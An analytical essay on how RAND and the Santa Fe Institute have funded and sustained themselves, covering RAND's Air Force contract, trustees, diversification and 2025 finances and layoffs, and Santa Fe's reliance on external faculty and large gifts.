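Two pages from the Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, disagree about the amount. One puts Ford's loan and a guaranteed bank loan at $1 million together. The other, *RAND Corporation*, reports that Ford alone lent $1 million and guaranteed the bank loan on top. Both pages list the same magazine history of RAND among their sources, so one of them probably misreports it. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles nonprofits, also gives $1 million as the total. Hounshell, who drew on RAND's archives, confirms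 both the loan and the guarantee but gives no figures. The combined total of $1 million has slightly better support, though the websites may have copied one another. Either way, the loan could not have replaced the Air Force's money, since $1 million came to less than $5,000 for each of the 200-odd professionals.

Money of this kind is working capital, which covers the gap between paying bills and receiving income. An institute that costs £3 million a year would need a £75 million endowment at a 4 percent payout rate, but only £750,000 of working capital if a sponsor pays all its costs three months late. Working capital earns nothing, however, so if the sponsor leaves, the institute has about three months to find another.

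Working capital also lets a new institute sign a lease, hire before its first payment arrives and survive a late check. RAND went further and put up its own building in Santa Monica, which Hounshell thinks gave the young organization "solidity and permanence". The guarantee would cost Ford nothing unless RAND failed to repay the bank, which RAND's contract with the Air Force made unlikely.

Ford enlarged the loan in 1952 so that RAND could diversify. The Philanthropy Roundtable lists the space industry, computers, industrial cost analysis and social problems among the new subjects. Space was not new to RAND, whose first report had been about satellites, and its own computer was running by the first half of 1953. The extra money probably mattered more because it came from outside the Air Force than because it opened new subjects. RAND could spend it on questions that no Air Force officer would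 have paid for, although it was still a loan that RAND would have to repay.

### What did the Air Force contract ask for?

The Air Force paid RAND to maintain a standing research staff, so no single delivery would end the arrangement. An ordinary research contract names a product, a price and a delivery date, and the researchers need another contract once they deliver. Hounshell quotes contract wording that describes Project RAND as "a continuing program of scientific study and research" meant to give the Air Force "independent objective analyses". His source is a 1960 memo by the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter. The wording probably comes from a later version of the contract than the first, because the Air Force became separate from the Army only in 1947.

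RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a book for the fiftieth anniversary of the arrangement, also lists principles the founders agreed on. The work would cover nearly all the Air Force's concerns, including broad policy, with an emphasis on long-term problems. RAND's analysts would have easy access to decision-makers, but service doctrine would not dictate their findings. RAND would choose the subjects and direction of its research "as much as possible". An anniversary book is likely to describe the arrangement favorably, and "as much as possible" leaves unclear who would decide if RAND and the Air Force disagreed. The satellite study shows that the Air Force could also request a specific study and get it.

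This came close to core funding, except that the work had to relate in some way to air power. Martin Collins, who ran the National Air and Space Museum's RAND interviews between 1985 and 1990, mainly asked why the Air Force, industry and universities wanted such an organization and kept supporting it. Part of the answer is in Arnold's letter. If planning has to come years before development, the sponsor cannot yet know which studies to order. Rivalry with the other services was another reason. Hounshell credits RAND's early studies with keeping the Air Force in a strong position on satellites and helping it take charge of the intercontinental missile program in 1954.

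RAND's research budget for the first half of 1949 gives some idea of how it used its freedom:

| Department | Share of research budget |
|---|---|
| Missiles | 29% |
| Electronics | 20% |
| Aircraft | 13% |
| Mathematics | 12% |
| Social science | 11% |
| Nuclear physics | 9% |
| Economics | 6% |

Missiles, electronics and aircraft took 62 percent, as one might expect of a former division of an aircraft company. The Air Force also paid for social scientists and economists, who together had 17 percent. They had come from a section that studied "military worth", or how to measure what a weapon or tactic contributes to winning a war. In December 1946 two of its members, John Williams and Olaf Helmer, met outside consultants to decide how the section should work. The Princeton mathematician Samuel Wilks wanted to stay close to hard data on weapons and their effects. Helmer wanted to study how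 people make decisions under uncertainty, and the group settled on something nearer to his view. Hounshell traces some of RAND's best research to that choice, which researchers and their advisers made among themselves.

The freedom also led to expensive mistakes. Edwin Paxson led RAND's first big attempt to find the best way to bomb the Soviet Union, a study that compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. It looked for the most damage per dollar in a single strike, and the answer was a huge fleet of cheap, old-fashioned bombers. Air Force officers, most of them pilots who wanted a faster and more advanced aircraft, hated this result. The study also ignored how little nuclear material the United States had for bombs. A second large study, on air defense, also failed to produce a general method, and by 1951 RAND had given up on a complete theory of air warfare. The Air Force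 kept paying, and RAND turned to narrower problems and did much better on them.

### Who were the trustees?

As a nonprofit corporation, RAND answered to its own board of trustees. The Air Force could decline to renew the contract, but it had no legal power to appoint RAND's president or dismiss a researcher.

Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, joined RAND's board in 1957 and later chaired it. In Columbia University's oral history *Frank Stanton*, he named Gaither as one of the men who started RAND. Other trustees he recalled from his years there were mostly scientists and heads of institutions, including the Nobel-winning physicist Ernest Lawrence, William Hewlett of Hewlett-Packard, Julius Stratton of MIT and Lee DuBridge of Caltech. Stanton recruited Philip Graham, the publisher of *The Washington Post*.

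None of these men was a serving officer, and their reputations did not depend on RAND. If a general had tried to suppress a study, they could have made the dispute embarrassing. But they were not outsiders to military research. MIT, for example, had grown quickly on Cold War research money. A board like this was likely to defend researchers' right to reach unwelcome conclusions about bombers, but less likely to ask whether RAND should be studying bombers at all.

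RAND's trustees also had less money in reserve than those of the Institute for Advanced Study. If RAND had lost its sponsor, its board would still have controlled the corporation but could not have paid the staff for long.

### The bomber bases

RAND's best-known study from these years began in 1951 with an Air Force request for help choosing sites for new overseas bomber bases, and the researchers then changed the question. The Air Force's first jet bombers had a short range, so many had to be based close to the Soviet Union to reach their targets. This also put them within easy reach of a Soviet atomic attack. Air Force planners assumed they would get enough warning to launch first, so they wanted the set of bases from which the bombers could do the most damage.

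Wohlstetter's team asked instead which bases would leave the United States with enough bombers to retaliate after a surprise attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Air Force has 100 bombers. From forward bases, all 100 can reach their targets if they take off first, but only 20 survive a surprise attack. From bases at home, where they need tankers to refuel them in the air, only 70 can reach their targets, but 60 of those survive a surprise attack. A planner who counts survivors would therefore pick the bases at home, even though the forward bases allow a larger first strike.

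The second way of counting is also better suited to preventing a war. If the Soviet Union could destroy most American bombers on the ground, it might gain by attacking first, and American commanders would be under pressure to launch at the first alarm. If most of the bombers would survive, the Soviet Union would gain much less from a surprise attack, and American commanders could wait. RAND's researchers worked on this problem under the name "crisis stability", according to RAND's *Our History*.

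The team recommended protecting vital base facilities and moving bombers farther back or home to the United States, using long-range aircraft and refueling tankers to cover the extra distance. This meant abandoning or fortifying many overseas bases. RAND analyst Carl Builder wrote in RAND's anniversary volume that the plan was unpopular with many in the Air Force and that the researchers made themselves even more unpopular by pushing it aggressively.

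The Air Force used the work anyway. INFORMS credits it with helping to shift American strategy toward deterrence based on a force that could survive a first strike. Time's admiring profile of Collbohm, *Top Hand at Rand*, put the savings from abandoned overseas bases at $1 billion a year, a figure best treated as rough. Hounshell agrees that no other RAND study influenced Air Force policy as much before 1962, but he warns that its fame has distorted the history of RAND. The study succeeded on a well-chosen problem, and most of RAND's work was very different.

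A consultant with a narrow contract would probably have delivered a list of base sites. Wohlstetter's team could spend time on a question the Air Force had not asked, and the Air Force kept paying while officers objected to the answer. The team also needed information about Air Force bases, aircraft and plans that few outsiders could have obtained.

RAND's access to secrets mattered even more in a 1954 report by Bruno Augenstein. Long-range missiles were then too inaccurate to be good weapons, even with atomic warheads. Augenstein had seen data suggesting that the hydrogen bomb, still under development, would be lighter and more powerful than expected. With a bomb that powerful, a missile could miss by a wide margin and still destroy its target. His report was important to the deliberations of a Pentagon committee that recommended building intercontinental missiles at once.

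### Federally funded research and development centers

RAND now does its national security research in federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC is a legal arrangement under which a private organization does long-term research for a government agency. The agency is supposed to use an FFRDC only when neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet the need as well.

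The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules, has long encouraged lasting ties between agencies and their FFRDCs, on the grounds that continuity attracts good staff. It has allowed agreements of up to five years, which the agency can renew after a review. An FFRDC gets more access than a normal contractor to government staff, sensitive data and other companies' proprietary information. In return, it must be free of organizational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to the agency and not use its access to compete with private companies.

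Douglas Aircraft could not have met those conditions in 1948, because it depended on selling aircraft to the agency that RAND advised. Smith explained the rise of nonprofit contractors generally in the same way, saying that agencies could not give weapons evaluation and strategic planning to commercial companies for fear of conflicts of interest. A university center would not have Douglas's conflict, but it would still have to find an agency with a lasting need for its advice, and few agencies had such a need for FHI's work.

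### Did a single sponsor narrow RAND's questions?

Historians have long argued about whether military money distorted American science in the Cold War. Paul Forman claimed in 1987 that it changed the content of research in quantum electronics as well as the institutions that did it, and Stuart Leslie extended the argument to MIT and Stanford. Roger Geiger and Daniel Kevles replied that Leslie had not shown how science would have developed without military money. They thought the money mostly added to research already under way.

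That reply is fairly persuasive for a university physics department that existed before the war, but it does not work well for RAND, which had no earlier research program. Hounshell calls RAND an "almost 'pure Cold War' institution". An article in American Heritage describes the result as a closed world in which RAND's researchers worked apart from everyone else, grew very sure of themselves and spread the idea that theirs was the only legitimate way to think about nuclear weapons.

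RAND's defense is that it often told the Air Force things it did not want to hear. The anniversary volume argues that the relationship survived because the Air Force had learned to value an independent opinion. Wohlstetter's bomber study supports this, and so does Paxson's, since no one trying to please pilots would have recommended a fleet of cheap bombers. But both studies were about how to deliver nuclear weapons. They show that RAND could reach its own conclusions, and in Wohlstetter's case change the question, but not that it could work on a different subject.

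RAND's mathematics is better evidence of breadth. Paxson's study required calculations beyond existing methods and computers, which helped motivate Richard Bellman's work on dynamic programming, a way of solving a long chain of decisions one step at a time. In 1955 RAND published a book of a million random digits that became a standard reference for engineers and economists. Military problems prompted many of these tools, but they were useful far outside the Air Force.

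Builder wrote in RAND's own book that people with radical ideas first had to get past skeptical colleagues and a nervous management, who had some reason to worry about challenging clients. He thought RAND's reputation for innovation owed more to stubborn individuals than to the research environment. In a 1958 paper in favor of bomb shelters, the physicist Herman Kahn implied that a RAND manager was unhappy about the paper's circulation outside the Air Force.

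A second sponsor did not necessarily help. In its early years, RAND's nuclear physics department designed an atomic-powered bomber on paper. Its radiation would probably have killed the pilots before they reached the target. After 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons program, became the department's main funder, and the secrecy that came with the commission's work eventually cut the department off from the rest of RAND.

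## How did RAND survive its disputes with the Air Force?

RAND could recommend bombers that pilots hated and still keep its contract, partly because the Air Force was free to ignore the advice. The Air Force lost that freedom in the 1960s, when the Secretary of Defense, who could overrule it, adopted RAND's methods and hired some of its best people. RAND's trustees responded to the resulting quarrel by looking for other customers. The Air Force now funds about a tenth of RAND's spending, though the US government as a whole still funds most of it.

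### RAND's methods reach the Pentagon

Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961 and wanted to compare the weapons requested by the Army, Navy and Air Force on cost and effectiveness. RAND had spent a decade working out how to do this, so he hired its people. Charles Hitch, who had run RAND's economics department, took charge of the Pentagon's budget. Henry Rowen, who had worked with Wohlstetter on the bomber bases, became a deputy assistant secretary. Under the new approach, as Time described it, an Air Force request for planes raised questions about everything from the supply of aluminum to the cost to taxpayers.

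The Air Force had paid for much of the research behind these methods, and its civilian superiors were now using them to question its requests. A general could ignore a RAND report he disliked, but he could not ignore a budget decision by the secretary. Air Force officers also had some reason to doubt RAND's loyalty. By the mid-1960s they could suspect that its advice favored former RAND staff in the secretary's office, much as aircraft companies in 1948 could suspect that it favored Douglas. By 1966 RAND and the Air Force had reached a stalemate over their contract.

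### The trustees look for other customers

On 14 July 1966 RAND's board decided to end the corporation's exclusive focus on military work and move into social welfare research. The historian David Jardini, who worked in previously closed RAND archives, gives the date in a project summary published by Grantome, a database of research grants. He wrote that RAND quickly found public and private funders for the new work and that by 1972 its research and methods were central to the social welfare movement. Grant applicants tend to describe their subjects as important, so "central" may be too strong, but the date and direction of the change are clear.

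In 1966 RAND's president, Franklin Collbohm, announced that he would retire at the end of the year, and RAND named Rowen, then 41, to succeed him. According to Time, the appointment made a turn to social problems more likely. Rowen had by then moved from the Pentagon to the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed the spending of every federal agency. He therefore knew the Air Force's critics and knew which civilian agencies had money and needed advice on how to spend it.

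The trustees could do all this because the Air Force had no vote on what RAND studied for others. The board also had its own connections to the Air Force's leaders. Frank Stanton told Columbia University's interviewers that these leaders occasionally met the trustees in special meetings, separate from board meetings. Promising officers also spent time in Santa Monica and sometimes joined the studies. These contacts probably helped RAND keep the Air Force as a sponsor while it looked for others. RAND has kept this form of governance. In its tax return for 2022, published by ProPublica, it counted 18 of its 24 voting trustees as independent.

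An institute that gets all its money from one sponsor must accept the sponsor's terms or close. If the sponsor supplies only 60 percent, the institute can refuse and survive, though with very painful layoffs, and both sides know this. RAND could therefore strengthen its position without replacing the Air Force, as long as it had enough other work to make a threat to leave believable.

### What the Pentagon Papers cost RAND

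The Pentagon Papers were a top-secret Defense Department history of how the United States became involved in Vietnam. RAND held a copy, and its former analyst Daniel Ellsberg leaked it to the press in 1971. Rowen resigned abruptly, according to his *New York Times* obituary (Grimes, 2015). He had been RAND's president for about four years and had led its expansion into domestic policy.

The leak threatened RAND's access to classified information, which its best military work, such as Augenstein's missile report, had depended on. By cutting off that access, the Pentagon could have badly damaged RAND's military research without canceling any contracts.

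It is hard to establish how much money RAND lost, if any. It kept its main military sponsor, the Air Force, which still places orders under Project AIR FORCE, the descendant of the original contract. It also helped that RAND had been developing its civilian business for five years when the leak happened. Research on housing or medical care needs no security clearance, so civilian customers had less reason to leave than the Air Force did.

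### Health insurance and a graduate school

The Health Insurance Experiment, which RAND ran for the federal government from 1974 to 1982, is the best evidence that its diversification was serious. Economists wanted to know whether people use too much medical care when it is free, or whether charging them makes them skip care they need. Comparing insured people with uninsured people cannot answer this, because people who expect to be ill are more likely to buy good insurance.

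RAND's researchers avoided the problem by randomly assigning about 2,750 families in six parts of the country to insurance plans. Some families received all their care free, while others paid a share of each bill, as much as 95 percent in some plans, up to a yearly limit based on income. Any large difference between the groups was therefore probably due to the insurance.

Families who had to pay part of the cost used noticeably less care, and on average their health was about the same. The exceptions were mainly poorer people who were already ill. Those with high blood pressure, for example, controlled it better when care was free. Both findings became standard evidence in American arguments about insurance, cited by opposing sides.

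RAND exaggerates when it credits its researchers with having "invented health insurance as we know it". Americans had insurance policies with deductibles and shared costs long before 1974, and RAND's Health Insurance Experiment measured the effects of such charges. But the experiment was as ambitious as anything RAND had done for the Air Force, had no military use, and took eight years. A sponsor is unlikely to have given it to an institute that might close before the work was finished.

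RAND opened its graduate school in 1970, while Rowen was president. The school, now named for the donor Frederick Pardee, offers doctorates in policy analysis and master's degrees in national security policy and in technology policy. Its students work on RAND's projects as part of their training, which gives RAND junior analysts and the students material for their writing.

The school has also helped RAND raise money. According to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to 30 September 2025, donors have given $76.4 million that RAND must keep permanently, and about half of it, $38.4 million, belongs to the school. Donors understand scholarships and named professorships, and they are harder to interest in the general running of a defense contractor. The Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) built its endowment without degree students, but unlike RAND, which began with a loan,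 it had a department store fortune to start with.

### Who pays RAND now?

RAND's auditors also check its federal funding separately each year. The table comes from RAND's *Uniform Guidance Supplementary Financial Report* (2026) and covers federal grants and contracts that reimburse RAND's costs. The totals for the Air Force, the Army and the secretary's office are sums of individual awards.

| Federal source, year to September 2025 | RAND's spending | Share |
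|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | $84.7m | 26% |
| Health and Human Services | $62.0m | 19% |
| Homeland Security | $56.7m | 18% |
| Air Force | $54.7m | 17% |
| Army | $45.6m | 14% |
| All others | $19.4m | 6% |
| **Total** | **$323.0m** | **100%** |

The defense secretary's office, whose use of RAND's methods caused much of the conflict with the Air Force in the 1960s, now spends considerably more at RAND than the Air Force does. RAND runs four federally funded research and development centers, one each for the defense secretary's office, the Air Force, the Army and Homeland Security. These four sponsors provide three-quarters of RAND's federal funding. Its health funding comes in well over a hundred much smaller awards, many of them grants from the National Institutes of Health.

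RAND says on its site that it has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, and its *How We're Funded* lists those whose projects came to at least $100,000. The list makes RAND's income look more varied than it is, partly because it counts thirteen parts of the National Institutes of Health and six military commands separately. Some of the money from the non-federal organizations on the list is also federal. The University of Michigan, for example, passed on parts of its own federal grants, and Puerto Rico's housing department hired RAND with $2.1 million of federal community development money. In all, $21.3 million of federal money reached RAND through other organizations.

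A better measure of dependence is the federal share of RAND's US contract and grant revenue, which was 92 percent, up from 89 percent the year before. That figure excludes gifts, investment returns and contracts with foreign governments, including those of Britain, Japan and Australia. Federal agencies supplied between 58 and 71 percent of RAND's total revenue of $555.7 million.

The terms also seem narrower than those of RAND's open-ended first contract. RAND now tells its auditors that its contracts specify the work, the timeline and the date of the final report. For example, the contract database HigherGov lists a one-year order that the Air Force placed in December 2025 and that no other company could bid on. It pays up to $1 million for about five people to study how to reduce the risks of replacing the Minuteman missile with the new Sentinel.

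But that order may be unrepresentative. The Air Force used more than fifty orders in the year to September 2025, and one accounted for $31.7 million, more than half the total spending. This largest order could leave RAND plenty of room to choose its questions, or it could be a bundle of assigned studies. The accounts do not show which, and the answer matters a lot to anyone hoping to copy the arrangement.

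### A surplus and a deficit in the same year

RAND finished the year to September 2025 with $16.3 million more than it started with. The money that donors had tied to a purpose or a future date grew by $24.6 million, but the money RAND can spend as it likes shrank by $8.3 million.

RAND's expenses rose 17 percent, from $464.5 million to $544.4 million. Revenue from contracts and grants stayed at about $426 million, with contract revenue falling from $353 million to $335 million while grants rose. Gifts nearly tripled to $96.7 million, so donors paid for part of the growth, including research on global risks such as AI. RAND says such gifts let it take on questions too big or too new for its clients, much as the Ford Foundation's money did in 1952.

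Promised gifts are a risky basis for hiring. RAND must record a firm promise as income in the year the donor makes it, even if the money arrives over several years, so a good year for fundraising can leave little to spend on salaries. RAND has reduced its dependence on the Air Force, but its private money depends heavily on one donor, a person or foundation that accounted for 68 percent of the $51.3 million in promised gifts RAND had not yet received.

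RAND also found that it had misclassified $9.3 million in gifts as restricted. The money was free to spend, in some cases because the donors' time limits had already passed. FHI, by contrast, had a grant it could not use. The $9.3 million was a small sum for RAND but would have funded a center like FHI for years.

RAND's $355 million endowment is small relative to its budget. RAND drew $15.3 million from it that year, under 3 percent of expenses, while IAS covers two-thirds of its operating costs from its endowment. To cover the same share at a payout rate of 5 percent, RAND would need an endowment of more than $7 billion. The trustees could spend about $210 million of the endowment in an emergency, because the board set that part aside itself and no donor restricts it. They have authorized extra withdrawals of up to 2 percent a year, on top of the usual 5, and RAND took one of these in the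 year of the deficit.

### The layoffs of October 2025

RAND announced 192 layoffs in October 2025, a few weeks after that financial year ended. *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (Casuso, 2025) reports that 73 were at the Santa Monica headquarters, which had about 800 employees. The jobs had 43 titles and included policy analysts, behavioral scientists and engineers, so the cuts were not limited to administration.

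RAND's spokesman, Jeremy Rawitch, called the cuts "difficult but necessary" and said RAND was "returning to staffing levels of a few years ago", but did not give a cause. The most likely cause is that RAND hired faster than its income grew. Its personnel costs rose by $43.6 million, or 13 percent, in a year when contract and grant revenue did not grow. RAND has not confirmed this explanation, and the government's cuts to research spending in 2025 may also have contributed. In accounts published the following April, RAND's managers said they did not expect any significant contract cancellations, so it is less likely that a single sponsor had withdrawn.

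The headquarters is another cost left over from plans for a larger RAND. Casuso reported that RAND designed the building for 1,150 people but that only about 225 come in on an average day. In August 2025 the city council approved a proposal that lets RAND lease or sell it. RAND still owed $85.3 million on the building's bonds, with payments due until 2042. The headquarters now mostly makes it harder for RAND to shrink, whereas having its own building in the 1950s made it look permanent.

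RAND laid off 192 people, which probably hurt morale, but its research continued. An institute with one sponsor and no savings would have had fewer choices.

### Is the US government one sponsor or many?

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), another nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, shows how quickly an office can stop paying. For decades IDA had supplied technical analysis to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, which Congress created in 1983 to get an independent view of whether new weapons worked. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's civilian staff from 118 to 30 and ended all its contractor support. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported that IDA then received notice terminating all its tasks for the office.

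IDA's president, the retired general Norton Schwartz, told his staff in a letter that the loss affected all of IDA and that it could not keep all its employees. IDA had thought this an "unlikely event". When CBS News reported on the letter, IDA had decided to reduce its workforce but had not dismissed anyone. The law still required the office to approve major weapons before full production, but neither that requirement, a long relationship, nor a real public need protected IDA, which helped the office.

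RAND has more protection against this kind of loss. Its largest order from the defense secretary's office was worth $46.2 million in the year to September 2025. Losing it would have cost RAND about 8 percent of its budget, which is serious but survivable. RAND's sponsors also answer to different people, so a defense secretary who cancels weapons studies has no power over grants for research on aging.

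An institute's sponsors could still all cut back at once, so the number of sponsors can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute has ten sponsors of equal size, each with a 5 percent chance of leaving in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least half leave in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. But if all ten are parts of one government, and that government has a 5 percent chance each year of cutting all their research budgets in half, the chance of losing half the income is at least 1 in 20. Adding ten more sponsors from the same government would barely change that.

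RAND is somewhere between these cases. Congress decides on defense and health budgets separately, and a war might increase one while a pandemic increases the other. But a government shutdown, a campaign against outside contractors or a president who dislikes RAND could affect most of its sponsors at once. One Pentagon agency, the Defense Contract Management Agency, also negotiates the rates at which the government reimburses RAND's overheads, for its health grants as well as its missile studies.

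The $210 million that RAND's trustees control is a rough measure of their protection against losing funding. If the Air Force had stopped paying in 2025, that money could have replaced its $54.7 million a year for nearly four years. If every federal agency had stopped paying, it would have lasted less than eight months. Some of it would also have taken time to withdraw, since more than a fifth of RAND's investments are in private funds that it cannot freely sell.

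## How has the Santa Fe Institute lasted without permanent professors?

The Santa Fe Institute (SFI) in New Mexico began in 1984 without an endowment like Princeton's or a sponsor like RAND's. Its founders wanted an endowment but failed to raise one. The institute studies complex systems such as economies, ecosystems and immune systems, whose overall behavior is hard to predict from their many interacting parts. It spent $17.0 million in 2024, less than a fifth of what the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) spends in a year. Most of its affiliated researchers draw their salaries from universities elsewhere.

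### Weekly meetings at Los Alamos

George Cowan was a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb and stayed on at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory near Santa Fe. In 1982 he began meeting weekly with senior colleagues there to discuss a new institute for questions that fell between academic disciplines. According to John German's *Conception to birth*, Cowan first had the idea in 1956 at a gathering in Aspen, where he was the only scientist in a discussion of literature. He returned to it after advising President Reagan's White House, which he found cared much more about politics than about scientific evidence. This is the official version, since German was the institute's communications director and relied partly on the memories of one founder, the physicist David Pines.

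Pines joined the meetings in 1983 and soon brought in Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Caltech. The group settled on an institute with renowned professors, PhD students and no departments. They incorporated it in May 1984 as the Rio Grande Institute, because a local treatment center for alcoholics already had the name Santa Fe Institute. Cowan later bought the name for $5,000.

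That autumn the MacArthur and Carnegie foundations gave $50,000 for two workshops where the founders could try out their plan on other scientists. The founders sent out many invitations because they expected most people to decline, but about 90 percent accepted. The roughly 60 participants included Carl Kaysen, who had directed IAS during the Bellah affair.

### A $250 million plan and an $83,000 budget

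A 1984 vision statement predicted that the institute would need an endowment of about $250 million within a few years. Gell-Mann wanted "3 units", meaning $300 million. Li Vigni (2025), in *The Santa Fe Institute’s Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, found a plan in the archives for $230 million. It set aside $80 million for forty professorships, $60 million to hire a hundred scientists, $20 million for laboratories, offices and classrooms, and the rest for other operating needs. At a payout rate of 4 percent, each professorship would have had $80,000 a year, almost as much as the institute's whole 1985 budget of $83,000.

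The founders knew many famous scientists but few rich people. Most early gifts were between $1,000 and $5,000, and many came from the institute's own board. Large foundations were wary of a new organization with no record, and government agencies were used to funding one discipline at a time. In 1986 Cowan hired a fundraiser, Ron Zee, but had only enough money to pay him for a few months, and Zee understood that he would have to raise the rest of his salary himself.

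Personal connections then brought in three larger sponsors. Cowan knew the head of research at the Department of Energy, who arranged $250,000 a year for four years. The National Science Foundation matched this after its director, Erich Bloch, came to dinner at Pines's house, where a former governor of New Mexico asked him how an agency that relied on experts in existing fields could support anything new.

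The bank Citicorp was the third. It had lost heavily on investments in Latin America, and John Reed, who was about to become its chief executive, wanted to know why its economists had not seen the trouble coming. A trustee met him by chance in 1986 and suggested that the institute might help. Reed paid for a two-week workshop in 1987 with ten economists and ten scientists from other fields, then committed $1 million over four years to a program on the economy as a complex system. The economist W. Brian Arthur left Stanford to lead it and became the institute's first resident fellow.

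These sponsors made the institute viable, but the sums were tiny compared with the original plan. The founders dropped that plan after 1991, when, according to Pines, they clearly had no hope of achieving it.

### Gell-Mann's complaint

In an October 1997 interview for Web of Stories, an online archive of scientists' recollections, Gell-Mann said he had long assumed that the institute would have permanent professors, as IAS does, and an endowment of $100 million to $200 million. He had thought rich people would pay for an exciting new venture if someone explained it to them properly.

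By then he thought the failure was mostly for the best, because a large fixed staff would have made it harder for the institute to adapt. But the institute had gone further and ruled out all long-term senior posts, which he called "silly". Research contracts need someone to look after them from year to year, and ideas need people who will stay with them. Few senior professors will leave a university for several years without some assurance that the post will last, even if they can do without tenure. He also thought that work combining many fields suited older researchers better than particle physics or mathematics did.

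He seems to have been right, because the institute has since kept several senior people for a long time. ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute*, a collection of the institute's tax filings, shows the physicist Geoffrey West, who interviewed Gell-Mann in 1997, on the payroll every year from 2013 to 2024. Another physicist, Sidney Redner, has been there since 2015, and Gell-Mann received $150,000 in both 2013 and 2014 as a distinguished fellow. Resident professors have renewable terms and no tenure, so the institute can keep someone for decades without promising to.

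### How external faculty keep costs down

The Santa Fe Institute's *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowship*, a call for applications that closed in September 2026, lists 10 resident faculty, 21 postdoctoral researchers and more than 100 external faculty. About 1,000 visitors come each year. The postdocs stay for up to three years and choose their own research. The external faculty have their main jobs at other institutions, and Li Vigni found that many people with long affiliations spend only a few weeks a year in Santa Fe.

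The institute's 2024 tax filing lists the pay of five resident professors, totaling $1.12 million, or about $225,000 each. These five are among the best-paid staff, so ten resident professors would cost at most about $2.25 million, or 13 percent of the institute's spending. Hiring 100 external professors at the same salary would cost $22.5 million a year, more than the institute's entire budget. Their universities pay their salaries instead, and the institute pays little more than the cost of their visits.

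The founders' plan for forty permanent professors would have cost $9.0 million a year at $225,000 each, while the institute's whole salary bill, including the president and administrators, was $8.0 million. Paying those forty people from an endowment with a 4 percent payout rate would require $225 million.

The remaining $9.0 million of spending in 2024 covered everything other than salaries, including staff benefits, buildings and workshops. Much of this is easier to cut than a professor's post, because an institute can hold fewer workshops or invite fewer people without dismissing anyone or breaking a promise.

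Relying on visitors only works in a field where universities already employ people. Santa Fe drew on physicists, biologists and economists who had secure jobs and wanted to do something unusual for a few weeks. Relying on them also gives the institute less control over what research gets done. In the late 1980s the founders tried to organize visiting scientists into formal research networks on subjects such as immunology and artificial intelligence, but none lasted. Pines said that they had "our own personal networks, period". The economics program did last, perhaps because it had its own money and someone in Santa Fe to run it. It outlived Citicorp's original commitment, and Arthur later became an external professor.

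The institute spread its ideas cheaply in the same way. It has held summer schools since 1988, and more than a thousand students had attended by 2010. Some external professors also started or ran similar institutes at home, including ones in Lyon and Barcelona. By 2012 there were more than sixty complexity institutes around the world, though not all followed Santa Fe's example. Li Vigni thinks the low cost helped, since a visiting center with a few permanent members needs little more than offices and computers.

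### Company membership fees

Since the 1990s, companies have also paid to belong to the institute's business network, now called the Applied Complexity Network (ACtioN). Members get access to the institute's researchers and meetings without having to commission a study. Their fees are close to core funding for the institute because they do not depend on any particular result.

Company fees cannot have been the main reason the institute survived. Tax filings normally put payments for services under "program services", which could also include other income, such as summer school tuition. That line peaked at $2.1 million in 2017, was $1.2 million in 2024, and has never covered more than a fifth of the institute's costs. But some people from the network may also have become donors or trustees, and that could have been worth far more than the fees.

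### The cuts of 2008

When the financial crisis came, about two-thirds of the institute's income came from private sources and the rest from government grants. It had taken in more than $11 million in 2007. In *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times*, West, who was then running the institute, told Grant that it was in no immediate danger but had decided on "a preemptive strike". It froze all salaries, suspended the renovation of a conference room and renegotiated the fees it paid to visiting scientists, workshop participants and speakers. West hoped that the freeze would be short and that the amount of research would stay about the same.

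The institute could make these mild cuts partly because it had few permanent commitments. RAND, by contrast, laid off 192 people in 2025. Santa Fe also cut early. West described the board's thinking as "Let's act now while we're still relatively comfortable."

By 2011 revenue was $11.3 million, about the same as before the crisis, and the institute was spending less than it took in. The cuts may have given the institute time, but donors funded its recovery. In 2012 revenue rose to $16.8 million, almost all of it from gifts and grants.

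### A few very large gifts

Around 2018 Ian and Sonnet McKinnon gave the Santa Fe Institute $3 million in a single payment for working groups, workshops and other core science. The institute called this one of the largest gifts in its history. An earlier McKinnon gift of $2.5 million set up a permanent fund for education.

In November 2021 Bill Miller, an investor and former chairman of the board, pledged $50 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Salk Institute Lands $100 Million From Qualcomm Founder*. The pledge was for research in complex systems and for larger programs and facilities. Miller had already given $5 million toward a second campus in nearby Tesuque. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Bill Miller III*, he also endowed a professorship that goes to whoever is president. The founders had wanted forty endowed professorships, and this is one of the few the institute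 has obtained.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $11.3m | $9.9m | $19.5m |
| 2015 | $22.2m | $11.6m | $34.3m |
| 2019 | $10.3m | $12.5m | $48.9m |
| 2021 | $57.8m | $12.0m | $93.5m |
| 2022 | $11.4m | $15.4m | $83.1m |
| 2023 | $9.2m | $16.7m | $49.6m |
| 2024 | $51.8m | $17.0m | $84.4m |

These swings are partly due to accounting. Like RAND, the institute records promised gifts up front, so it probably counted most of Miller's pledge in 2021. Some of the deficits in 2022 and 2023 may only mean that it was spending that money.

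The drop in 2023 is harder to explain. Net assets fell by $33.5 million, but the deficit accounts for only $7.4 million of that. Falling investments are an unlikely cause, since stock markets rose strongly that year. The institute may have taken a promised gift off its books. If it then recorded the gift again under new terms, the $51.8 million of revenue in 2024 would include money it had already counted in 2021. The filings do not show whether the institute had one large windfall in those four years or two.

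The Santa Fe Institute spent 41 percent more in 2024 than in 2021, and its revenue in 2022 and 2023 would not have covered spending at the 2024 level. Not all of its $84.4 million in net assets is invested, but even if it were, a 4 percent payout would provide $3.4 million a year, or a fifth of its expenses. The institute will need more large gifts to avoid shrinking again.

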